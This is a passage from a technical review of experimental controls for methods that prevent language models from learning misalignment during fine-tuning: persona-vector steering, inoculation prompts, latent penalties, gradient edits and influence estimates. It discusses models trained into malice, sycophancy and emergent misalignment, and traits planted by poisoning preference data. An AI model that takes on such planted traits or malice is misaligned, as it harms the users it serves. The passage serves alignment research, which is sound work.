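| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Same training with a penalty weight of zero | Data, settings, prompts, judges | Three in one domain, two in six others | Seeds in one domain; differences between domains in the other six | Blocking greatly reduces misalignment after one pass |
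| Bhalla and colleagues | Preference training on the same poisoned data | Starting model, data, prompts | One result shown | Each result is a share of sampled answers | Several interventions reduce traits planted in the data |
| Follow-up steering experiments | Same training at strength zero | Data, questions, judge | One result shown | None given | Steering can reduce hallucination at some cost in learning |

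### Few runs and large effects

In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, the steered and unsteered runs used the same adapter settings and made three passes through the same 4,681 malicious examples. Malice was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. The error bars, ±0.6 and ±2.0 points, are standard errors over each model's 200 answers, so they don't include variation between seeds.

Grant and colleagues repeated six earlier runs in a later experiment, apparently with the same seed. The new models' answers were all identical to the originals, and only the judge's scores differed, by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that training was deterministic, which makes the 58-point fall believable as the effect in a single run, but it doesn't show the average effect.

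The fall is large enough to make up for much of this. Two runs of one recipe would rarely differ by 58 points unless the standard deviation between seeds were above 21 points. That seems unlikely when the training data contain such direct examples of malice, and the unsteered versions of all four chat models in the study scored between 90 and 93. Steered models may vary more, since their scores are further from the top of the scale.

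Malice also fell with every increase in steering strength on a version of the data in capital letters, from 93.2 in the unsteered model to 1.4 at strength 9. If the vector had no effect, nine models would come out in exactly this order about once in 360,000 tries. Steering also lowered the score for seven traits on one model and for malice on three others, by at least 13 points each time. There is therefore strong evidence that steering lowers the scores for most traits, but the average size of the reduction remains uncertain.

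But on Qwen3-4B, steering barely lowered the hallucination score, from 99.2 to 98.5. The first evil vector for that model also failed, because the model refused to play an evil character and there were no evil answers to average. The researchers then computed a second vector from another model's answers, which lowered malice by 48 points. They disclose the change, but the 48-point drop is best read as the better result of two attempts.

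The measured effect also depends on the judge. Grant and colleagues had a second judge rescore 192,000 answers, and this didn't significantly reverse any of 5,005 rankings between pairs of models. But the second judge's malice scores were typically about 8 points higher, and up to 32 points higher for some mid-scale models. A steered model's score of 33 has much more room to rise than an unsteered model's 92, so the effect would probably be smaller than 58 points with the second judge.

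Ustaomeroglu and Qu can better support a claim about averages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, using three seeds, and tested it on 29 unrelated prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. With the penalty weight λ set to zero, 40% of answers were misaligned. This fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though the stronger penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. With three runs per group, the 37-point fall is convincing if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 16 points. For the 19-point fall, the standard deviation must be below about 8 points, which is less certain because emergent misalignment varied so much between seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

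The same 20 latents also worked in six other domains, such as legal advice and insecure code, with two seeds in each. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the intended bad advice fell by about 4%. The latents came from a model trained on financial advice, so these results make it unlikely that they were specific to that one run.

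The error bars for the six domains are the standard deviation between domains divided by √6. These bars suggest how much the average might change with six other similar domains. They mix real differences between domains with variation between seeds, and they don't include variation from the choice of prompts. There are only 29 prompts, so changing the verdict on one moves a model's score by 3.4 points.

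A larger set of 42 latents did even better, but its results are harder to use. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested it in all six domains after comparing 15 sets on financial advice, so selection may have inflated its advantage. Their paper also gives conflicting results for it at λ = 10,000, with a 97% reduction in misalignment and a 40% improvement at the intended task in the text, but 95% and 25% in a figure caption.

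### Continued training as the control

Grant and colleagues' most useful lesson about controls is that the results of inoculation prompting depend heavily on how many different instructions are used. For each training example, they usually chose at random from three instructions to be evil, whereas earlier researchers used a single fixed one. After training on the malicious data, the original chat model had a malice score of 1.7 with one instruction, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

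They also tested whether single instructions could reduce malice that a model had already learned. They began with three models that differed in how long they had trained on malicious data, then trained each one further on such data, with and without an instruction:

| Earlier training | Malice at start | After further training, no instruction | After further training, one instruction (mean of six) | Change from start | Change from no instruction |
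|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 25.5 | −8.7 | −4.8 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 23.8 | −17.4 | −8.7 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 22.3 | −12.7 | −10.4 |

The first row is the case mentioned earlier, in which malice fell by 3.9 points even without an instruction. Using the starting model as the control would have nearly doubled the apparent benefit. It would also have made the model with 146 steps of earlier training seem to benefit most, instead of the one with 100.

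Each row has only one run without an instruction, so that change in ranking could be chance. The 4.8 points seem less likely to be chance, because the six models trained with different instructions had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. But that spread reflects different instructions and may not include the variation between seeds. The published p-value of 0.019 comes from comparing scores across the 20 test questions, so it doesn't include the variation between seeds.

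Steering at strength 2 reduced malice scores to about 2 in all three models. This was around 30 points lower than with continued training, so the choice of control mattered much less.

In multi-stage training, several earlier models could serve as the control. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B, such as overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. They first rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset, then added the trait to the preferred answers for 5% of the prompts used in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The untreated run is DPO on the poisoned data without an intervention. Compared with that run, steering, inoculation prompting and a corrected reward all substantially reduced the traits, while removing individual tokens worked less well for traits spread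 across a whole answer.

These comparisons support the claim that the interventions changed what DPO taught. Bhalla and colleagues also wanted to return each trait to the level it would have had without poisoning, and checking this requires another control. The clean model in their chart had not gone through DPO. Ordinary DPO may make a model more formal or more cheerful, so a better reference would be a model that went through both stages on clean data.

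For formatting habits such as bold text and emoji, which DPO taught without any poisoning, they report a recovery score, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before DPO. If a model used emoji in 10% of its answers before DPO and 30% after it, a treated model at 15% would score 75%. This makes different habits comparable, but it magnifies noise when DPO had little effect. If the rates were 10% before and 12% after, a change of one percentage point in the treated model's rate would move its recovery score by 50 points.

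### Random vectors and other traits

To test whether the evil vector's direction mattered, Grant and colleagues trained another model with a random vector of the same length. Its malice score was 98% of the untreated level, or about 90. We can then split the effect of steering into two parts:

(33.3 − 90) + (90 − 91.7) ≈ −57 − 2

About 57 of the 58 points depend on using the evil vector instead of a random one. Before training, the random vector raised the model's average loss from 3.70 to 3.94 and the evil vector raised it to 3.97, so the two disrupted the model about equally. General disruption is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in malice. The random-vector arm apparently used only one vector, so it doesn't show whether some other random directions would do better.

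A vector for another trait is a stricter control because it represents something the model can express. A sycophancy vector of the same length left malice at 95% of the untreated level. But this control can be misleading if the traits overlap. At strength 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in models trained on sycophantic data, so it would have been a poor control in that experiment. In the reverse test, the sycophancy vector at strength 5 left malice at 81.4.

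For inoculation prompting, the corresponding controls are neutral instructions and random sentences. After training with these, 95% and 97% of the malice remained, respectively. These results count against one simple account of inoculation, in which the model learns to be malicious only when it sees a familiar cue. If any cue could play this role, a random sentence should have reduced malice as much as an instruction to be evil did.

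Instructions to be sycophantic gave much less consistent results. On average, 66% of the malice remained, but the scores of individual models ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. The best of these instructions reduced malice more than the three evil instructions did. Someone who tested only one sycophantic instruction could have concluded either that other traits are useless for inoculation or that they work extremely well.

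Changing the system prompt at evaluation made the sycophantic instructions look even better. Malice in models given these instructions fell by another 51 points, from roughly 60 to 9, while the unprotected model's score fell by only 7. The steered model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8. An arbitrary cue isn't enough to protect a model, but context evidently has some effect, so a control that seems to have little effect under one system prompt may have a large effect under another.

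For latent penalties, the equivalent of a random vector is a random set of latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalizing 20 random latents didn't reduce misalignment. Penalizing the 20 latents that had changed most during ordinary fine-tuning, without first testing whether they affected behavior, reduced it only partly. The result for random latents is weaker evidence than it looks, because most latents are inactive on any given text, so penalizing random ones may hardly constrain training. A fairer control would use latents about as active as the chosen ones.

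A control that shuffles the signs avoids this problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same latents but randomly changed which ones they penalized for rising and which for falling. Blocking became much less effective, so the direction of the penalty matters as well as the choice of latents.

### Forcing the gradient's direction

Grant and colleagues also used a random direction as a control for their gradient edits. After one pass through the data, the malice scores were:

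| Data | Direction edited | No edit | Forced away from it | Forced towards it | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Harmless | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the gradient away from the evil direction almost eliminated malice, while doing the same with a random direction had no clear effect. A 90-point difference is convincing even from single runs. It shows that the sign of the gradient's component along the evil direction can determine whether the model becomes malicious.

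These results don't show that models normally learn malice through this component. Removing it had almost no effect, so the model could learn malice without it. Forcing the gradient towards the evil direction while training on harmless data produced a malice score of 97.7, so this edit can create the trait by itself. It also lowered the model's coherence from 89.4 to 31.0.

Removing the component during steering helps estimate how much of steering's protection depends on it. After one pass, the steered model scored 23.6 for malice, or 43.2 with the component removed. Steering had lowered malice by 66 points, and removing the component undid about 20 of them, or 30%. That 30% is rough because each condition was run only once. A standard deviation of more than about 7 points between runs would put the 20-point difference in doubt.

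### Choosing strength by a harmless trait

Comparisons of steering with inoculation prompting depend on the strength chosen for each, since a strong version of one will usually beat a weak version of the other. Grant and colleagues chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with a harmless trait, writing in capitals, which they had added to the malicious data.

They decided how to choose the inoculation prompts and steering strength before seeing the results. They took the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of the untreated model's capitals. That set had three prompts and gave 54.8% capitals, against 99.4% without any defense. They then took the steering strength with the closest result, which was strength 2, at 50.8%. They made both choices on questions that they didn't use for the main results.

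On the questions used for the main results, the two methods compared as follows:

| Method | Malice | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
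| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

At the chosen settings the methods look equally good, with malice at about 32 or 33. If the rule had required the model to keep about 97% of its capitals instead of half, steering would have been 20 points ahead. Reporting the whole trade-off is therefore more informative than reporting a single matched pair. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do this for their penalty, steering, inoculation prompting and other methods by varying the strength of each and plotting the reduction in misalignment against success at the intended task.

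The table also helps distinguish selective suppression from a general failure to learn. The unsteered model had learned both traits almost completely after the first of its three passes. At strength 1, the steered model learned nearly all the capitalization but was 32 points less malicious, which would be hard to explain by slower learning alone. At strength 3, it learned very little of either trait, so its low malice score is weaker evidence of selective suppression.

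A single inoculation prompt that asked only for capital letters was even less selective, cutting malice to 18% of its untreated level. When the training recipe was changed to a higher learning rate and a single pass, the same prompt left 79% of the malice. How selective inoculation appears therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

This way of matching strengths doesn't always work. For pirate speech, inoculation blocked the harmless trait at every setting, so no match was possible. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation left malice at 0.9 and capitalization at 83%, while steering left them at 55.8 and 97%. The gap in malice is so large that inoculation was probably the stronger defense there, even though the inoculated model also learned less capitalization.

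Follow-up experiments on preventative steering compared the methods' side effects at equal levels of the unwanted trait. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Because learning unfamiliar facts might also encourage a model to make things up, they compared steering against hallucination during training with steering against it afterwards, using strengths that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

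Without steering, accuracy on the new facts rose from 6% to 93%. It reached 79% with steering during training (preventative steering) and 37% when the researchers instead steered the finished model. Preventative steering therefore reduced learning by 14 percentage points, even though accuracy still rose by 73 points. The large difference between 79% and 37% favors preventative steering, but with one result at each strength, the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

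These results don't contradict Grant and colleagues' finding that steering reduced hallucination by only 13 points. Their data consisted of deliberate hallucinations and they steered a single layer, whereas the follow-up used true facts and steered every layer.

### Steering on harmless data

If preventative steering only stopped a model from learning a trait, it would change nothing when the data don't teach that trait. The follow-up experiments tested this with three sets of medical answers: one full of mistakes, one correct, and one the model had written itself.

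Training on the correct or self-written answers didn't produce unwanted traits, with or without steering. But steering lowered the scores for sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels, to about zero. So besides preventing learning, the vector pushed the weights away from traits that the model already had to a small degree. The malice score was near zero from the start, so this test couldn't have revealed such a push for malice.

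Grant and colleagues found a similar effect in models that were already malicious. At each strength they tried, the amount of malice that steering removed from such a model was within 3 points of the amount it prevented in the original chat model. The final score depended on the strength of the vector and hardly at all on whether the model had already learned the trait.

A harmless-data arm can therefore help split the total effect. Suppose steering lowers sycophancy from 80 to 20 on data that teach it and from 15 to 0 on harmless data. Perhaps 15 of the 60 points come from a general push against sycophancy, and the other 45 depend on what the data taught. This division is rough because a score can't fall below zero, so the drop on harmless data might have been larger if the score had started higher.

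The harmless arm is also a practical test for a lab that doesn't know whether its data contain a problem. In the follow-up experiments, steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This suggests that steering did little harm to general knowledge, but it doesn't rule out other side effects, such as making the model less willing to agree with a user who is right.

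### Misalignment that returns with longer training

Blocking worked well in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments after one pass through the data. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes.

The right control for this result is a run with λ = 0, the same constant learning rate and two passes. The 40% in untreated models after one pass doesn't show that blocking had almost stopped working, because those runs had fewer steps and a learning rate that decayed to zero. If the control reached 60%, blocking would still be preventing 28 points of misalignment, but if it reached only 35%, blocking would be preventing just 3. We can't tell which is true from the rise within the treated run.

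Ustaomeroglu and Qu also investigated how misalignment returned. The penalty stayed close to zero, so the blocked latents had not become active again. Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after the penalized one, so training didn't need to change those layers. They then took the model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its activation at the penalized layer with the original model's as it generated each token. This eliminated the misalignment, so the later layers couldn't produce it alone. The most likely explanation is that the earlier layers had learned to represent misalignment through features outside the blocked set.

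To test this, they searched the misaligned model for new latents and trained again with the set enlarged to 100. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20, but this may be partly because the set was larger, since larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more. Training with 100 latents from the original search alone would show whether the new ones mattered.

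## What can be said when the untreated run is too costly

Most labs can afford to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model twice, but they rarely repeat their largest training runs. A lab may therefore have a model trained with the vector but no model trained the same way without it. Cheaper comparisons can partly replace the missing run, but each one estimates something other than the learning counterfactual, so using it as a replacement requires an extra assumption.

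### Branching from a late checkpoint

If the lab saved the full training state partway through, it can resume from that point twice, once with the vector on and once with it off, running only the remaining steps each time. Comparing the two runs estimates the vector's effect from the branch point to the end. Treating this as the effect of steering throughout training assumes that the earlier steps would have added little to it.

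In the one-parameter example, a late branch misses much of the effect. Steering for all 20 steps changes b by −0.70, but steering from step 10 onwards changes it by −0.52, and steering for only the last two steps changes it by −0.15. A decaying learning rate makes late branches even less informative. Under a linear decay to zero, the last 10% of steps contribute only 1% of the learning rate summed over the run, so almost any intervention would seem to do nothing there.

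How much a late start matters also depends on the method. Grant and colleagues found that steering lowered malice about as much in an already malicious model as in the original, while inoculation prompts lost nearly all their effect in the malicious model. A late branch might therefore have given a fair estimate for steering but a very misleading one for the prompts.

If a lab has only a treated run, its saved checkpoints were already trained with the vector on. Switching the vector off at one of them shows whether the trait appears once steering stops. But the branch with the vector off and the branch that keeps it on both carry the effects of the earlier steering, so neither shows what the model would be like if it had never been trained with the vector.

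Branching can also save less compute than it seems to, because continuations of one checkpoint can differ widely in their results. With the typical standard deviation of 10 points from Feng and colleagues' experiments on admitting failure, estimating a difference to within about 9 points would take ten branches per arm. If the branches start halfway through training, they use as much compute as ten complete runs. The result would still apply only to that checkpoint, and a checkpoint from another run might respond differently.

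### Many pairs on a smaller model

For the price of one large run, a lab may be able to train dozens of pairs of small models, one with the intervention and one without. This gives a precise estimate of the average effect on the small model, which is useful here only if the effect carries over to the large one.

A vector can't be reused in a model of a different width, because the activations have a different length. The lab has to extract a new vector and choose a new layer and strength, so the assumption is about this whole procedure.

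Some effects seem to hold across model sizes. Nadaf removed a low-dimensional "persona" subspace from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. He reports that Drake and Eberstadt found a reduction with the same operation at two other model sizes, using a different fine-tuning method. In his experiment, the model also stopped giving the narrow harmful advice it was trained on, so the operation may have blocked more than the general misalignment.

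Side effects can change with scale even when the main effect doesn't. The penalty that Feng and colleagues used to make admissions of failure more consistent reduced the number of problems their 1.5-billion-parameter models solved. In 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, it slightly increased that number. A lab that tested only the small model would have wrongly expected the penalty to make the larger one solve fewer problems.

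Training data also provides indirect evidence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on one behavior, separately for each of four models. The 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo2 shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Rewriting the examples ranked highest or lowest for the smallest model usually changed the larger models more than rewriting random examples did. But the size of the change varied, which suggests that a small model is a better guide to where an intervention will work than to how well it will work.

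The error bar should include this uncertainty. Suppose thirty small pairs give an average effect of −20 points with a standard error of 2, and effects differ between models with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error for the large model is then √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2, and training more small pairs can't bring it below 10. Training fewer pairs at each of several sizes would be better, and would also show whether the effect shrinks as models grow.

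### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach is to calculate how the outcome would respond to a small change in the treatment, without training another model. Ilyas and Engstrom do this for training data. They designed their method, MAGIC, for questions about one specific model, and it computes the derivative of that model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. It applies the chain rule backwards through the whole run:

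1. Train the model deterministically, then compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and optimizer state.
2. Go back one step and calculate how much a change in each example's weight at that step alone would have changed the output.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the state before that step.
4. Repeat the second and third steps back to the start of training, and add up the contributions.

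The same calculation works for the steering strength c in the one-parameter example. Raising c by a small amount δ at the last step lowers the final b by 0.1δ. Raising it only at the step before lowers the final b by 0.09δ, because the last step undoes a tenth of the change. Over 20 steps, these contributions add up to a derivative of −0.878. Multiplying the derivative by c = 0.8 gives the exact effect of steering, about −0.70, because the final b is linear in c.

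Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining models on many subsets of the training data, each missing a random 1% of the examples, and comparing the true loss on a test example with the loss MAGIC predicted. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. On the same tests, earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma.

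MAGIC takes more computation than the untreated run it would replace. A long run has too many intermediate states to store, so the method recomputes most of them by repeating stretches of training. Computing one derivative therefore takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, which is all the untreated run requires. The method is worthwhile when there are many possible changes to compare, such as the steering strengths at every layer and step, because one derivative covers all of them.

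A derivative describes the effect of small changes, and a strong steering vector is a large change. MAGIC's predictions got worse when the deletions grew from 1% to 20% of the data. Grant and colleagues' scores on the capital-letter data suggest how badly a derivative could fail to predict the effect of steering.

At strength 2, malice was 32.5 and falling by about 18 points per unit of strength. Extrapolating that slope back to strength 0 gives an untreated score of about 69, when the actual score was 93. Between strengths 3 and 9 the average slope is less than 3 points per unit, and extrapolating from the score of 1.4 at strength 9 gives only 27. The curve flattens because malice can't fall below zero, so a lab with only the strongly steered model would greatly underestimate the effect of steering.

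The outcome must also change smoothly with the setting. Roughly, doubling a small change should double its effect. Ordinary training often fails this requirement, which is unsurprising given how easily tiny changes early in training send two runs apart. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found that derivatives through standard training were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They propose a test of smoothness that needs three training runs. For steering, f(c) would be the outcome at strength c, and the test would compute

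|f(c + 2h) − 2f(c + h) + f(c)| / h²

for a small h. A large value means that the slope changes quickly and is a poor basis for prediction.

Changing the recipe can often make training smoother, but the derivative is then that of the changed recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred ordinary steps at the start were enough to make the rest of training smooth. A derivative taken only after those steps excludes the effect of anything that happens during them, much as branching does. Fine-tuning may be easier to differentiate, since it begins from a pre-trained model.

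Finally, the outcome has to be differentiable with respect to the weights, which rules out a judge's score for sampled answers. Nadaf instead uses the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers minus that of fixed aligned ones. But this margin can change differently from the rate at which a judge finds sampled answers misaligned, so even a perfect prediction of the margin could be wrong about behavior.

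Engstrom and colleagues define these derivatives for any continuous training setting, and they also used them to find a learning-rate schedule. Their definition therefore covers steering strength, but nobody seems to have published a test of that use. The high correlations for deleted data don't show that the derivatives would work for steering strength.

Differentiating several runs could in principle estimate a distributional effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did this for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They predicted how the distribution of outputs would change if part of the data were removed, and their prediction was closer than the original distribution to the results of actual retraining. A lab that can't afford one untreated run is unlikely to have the several full treated runs this method needs.

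### Influence estimates in realistic fine-tuning

Influence functions are a cheaper approximation that uses only the finished model. The influence of example i on a behavior f is

−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the example's loss and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum, and for a language model H is so large that researchers have to approximate it as well.

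Luo and colleagues tested such estimates for abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, deleted or double-weighted each group, and retrained with the data order fixed. The effects on abstention were weak and inconsistent across the four models, and some were in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weight further didn't produce a consistent dose-response pattern.

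The effects were small in a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the HarmBench safety score from 84.1% to 81.6%, while doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it raised the score to 86.3%. Differences this small could easily be noise between runs, in which case the predicted effects were too small to detect.

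Rewriting the answers worked much better. When the researchers replaced the answers in the first group with statements of compliance, the HarmBench score fell to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% after the same change to random examples. The estimates were useful for choosing where to intervene, but they did not predict the effect of a realistic change in weight.

Other retraining studies also support a limited use of influence estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three versions of these estimates on small language models. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but how many were relevant, and in what way, depended on the setting. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) validated its approach with 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters each, but cautions that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of an effect and that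 influence functions may miss redundancy. If ten examples teach the same thing, removing any one of them may have no effect even though removing all ten would.

This evidence doesn't refute MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly and follows the whole run. MAGIC's tests were also easier in some respects, since random deletions are small, scattered changes and a test loss is steadier than judged behavior. A steering study is much closer to Luo and colleagues' setting, since both involve a deliberate change and a behavioral outcome. For now, it would be unwise to report an influence estimate as the effect of a vector.

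### A few full runs and a borrowed variance

A lab that can do only one full untreated run can compare it with the treated run and take the spread between seeds from a smaller model. Nadaf similarly applied his pooled variance to conditions of the same model that he had trained only once. Both methods assume that the spread is the same where it is measured and where it is applied.

As before, a difference between two single runs exceeds ordinary seed variation if it is more than 2.77σ. Nadaf cites a result from Drake and Eberstadt in which steering *away* from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, with one seed per arm. This 27-point rise passes the test only if σ is below about 9.7 points, which may not be true of that recipe.

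Using a smaller model's σ for a larger one is risky. In Feng and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the standard deviation of admitted failures was 18.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 28.1 at 7 billion. These give thresholds of 51 and 78 points, so under the smaller model's threshold, a 60-point difference between two of the larger models would wrongly seem to exceed seed variation. For puzzles solved, the smaller model's σ would have been an even worse estimate.

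An intervention can also change the spread. It is safer to train several small models with the vector and several without it, and to use 1.96√(σ₁² + σ₀²) as the threshold. If σ seems to grow with model size, the lab should use a larger value than any it has measured.

### What to write about a single treated run

Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that comparing one run of each recipe assumes that training the same recipe twice would give the same score. With a single treated run, even the second score is missing. Suppose a large model scored 20 for flattery before fine-tuning and 25 after fine-tuning with a vector that the lab then removed. These statements would be justified, given hypothetical results for each kind of evidence:

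| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The treated run alone | "The model trained with the vector scored 25, up from 20 before fine-tuning." |
| Several branches per arm from step 300 | "From this checkpoint, keeping the vector on for the remaining steps lowered flattery by about 8 points." |
| Thirty pairs of a small model | "The same procedure lowered flattery by 30 points on average in a smaller model. We have not measured its effect in this one." |
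| One untreated full run and a borrowed σ | "The treated model scored 35 points below one untreated model, more than two runs would usually differ if their spread is like the smaller model's." |

The treated run alone doesn't support the claims "the vector prevented flattery", "the vector made this model safer" or "without the vector, this model would have been a flatterer". The rise from 20 to 25 also doesn't show that the vector failed, because the untreated model might have scored 80.
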